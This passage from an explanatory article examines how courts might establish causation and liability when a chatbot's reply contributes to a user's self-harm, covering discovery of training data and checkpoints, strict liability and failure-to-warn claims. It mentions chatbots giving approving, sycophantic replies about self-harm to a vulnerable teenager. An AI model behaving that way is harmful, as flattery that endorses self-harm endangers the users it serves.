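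Some legal tests are broader than "but for" causation. Garcia's complaint alleges that Character.AI's design was "a substantial factor" in her son's death. Courts can use that test when either of two causes would have been enough to cause the harm alone, as when two fires merge and burn down a house. Under that test, two forums might both count as causes if text from either would have been enough to give a model the same approving attitude toward self-harm.

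A plaintiff who linked the forum to the reply would still have to show that the reply contributed to the death, and that the developer was either at fault for using the forum's pages or legally responsible for the result.

### What a court would have to order

To test whether a forum caused a reply, experts would need several kinds of material from the developer:

- the full conversation, the exact version of the model, any hidden instructions or stored memories, and any web pages it retrieved;
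- the pretraining corpus after filtering, with web addresses and a record of how often the model read each page;
- the post-training examples, preference data and scoring rules;
- checkpoints (saved copies of the model), especially the base model and the versions before and after each stage of post-training;
- the training code, with enough computing power to repeat training with and without the forum.

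In *The New York Times*'s copyright suit, OpenAI let the newspaper's experts search training data on machines it provided. A similar search could settle part of the question, namely whether a forum was in a chatbot's training data and how many of its pages the developer used.

A court is much less likely to order that pretraining be repeated, because US federal rules limit disclosure to what is proportional to the needs of a case. The experts could test sycophancy and other rival causes by repeating only the post-training from the saved base model. They could also train small models on the disclosed corpus with and without the forum, but a company could fairly object that larger models learn differently.

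The material may also be split among several companies. According to Garcia's complaint, by 2024 Character.AI had moved from its own models to open ones, such as Meta's Llama, which it trained further. The company that served a harmful reply from such a chatbot may never have had the pretraining corpus.

### Liability without a known source

A plaintiff can win without any of this evidence. Under strict liability, as JURIST explains, a court can hold a defendant liable without proof of negligence or ill intent. The plaintiff still has to prove that a defect caused the harm, but the defect can be in the product as a whole. Law professor John McGinnis objects that such a rule could discourage AI systems that do more good than harm, and that courts can't know enough to weigh all its consequences.

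A failure-to-warn claim depends on what would have happened if the same chatbot had carried a warning. Garcia alleged that she would have kept her son off the app if she had known the danger. A missing-safeguard claim depends on what would have happened if the same model had had a filter that blocked harmful replies. Adding a warning or a filter doesn't change the training data, so neither side has to find out which documents taught the model to write harmful replies. California's law on companion chatbots, which the parents in the Gemini case invoke, also requires operators to have a protocol for preventing self-harm content, wherever the model learned it.

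A claim that a developer chose its training data carelessly is harder to prove, because the plaintiff would have to show that a model trained on better-filtered text would probably not have given the reply. The filtering experiments so far don't support a confident answer either way. That may be one reason plaintiffs have concentrated on warnings, safeguards and sycophancy.
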